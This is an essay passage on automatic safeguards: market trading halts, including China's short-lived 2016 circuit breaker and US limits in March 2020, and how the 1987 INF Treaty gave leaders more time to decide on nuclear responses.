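**Automatic pauses slow trading.** The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have helped, but a badly designed pause can cause the rush it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close that after the first halt, traders hurried to sell before the second. The rule closed the market twice in four trading days, and regulators dropped it. American limits are further apart,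 at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the market hit the first limit on four days and never reached the second. Even a well-designed pause stops people from selling when they urgently need to.

Some decisions are too dangerous to leave to any automatic rule, and the only remedy is to allow more time for them. In *L'administration de la peur*, Virilio describes missiles in Europe so close to their targets that only computers could have reacted to an attack. He credits George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev with procedures to prevent a nuclear strike that no human being had decided on. But it was Ronald Reagan who signed the 1987 treaty with Gorbachev that removed the missiles Virilio names, the Soviet SS-20s. The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Some of these could have reached their targets in about ten minutes, while an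 intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. By giving up weapons that their generals had wanted, both governments gained perhaps twenty minutes to think. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having broken it.
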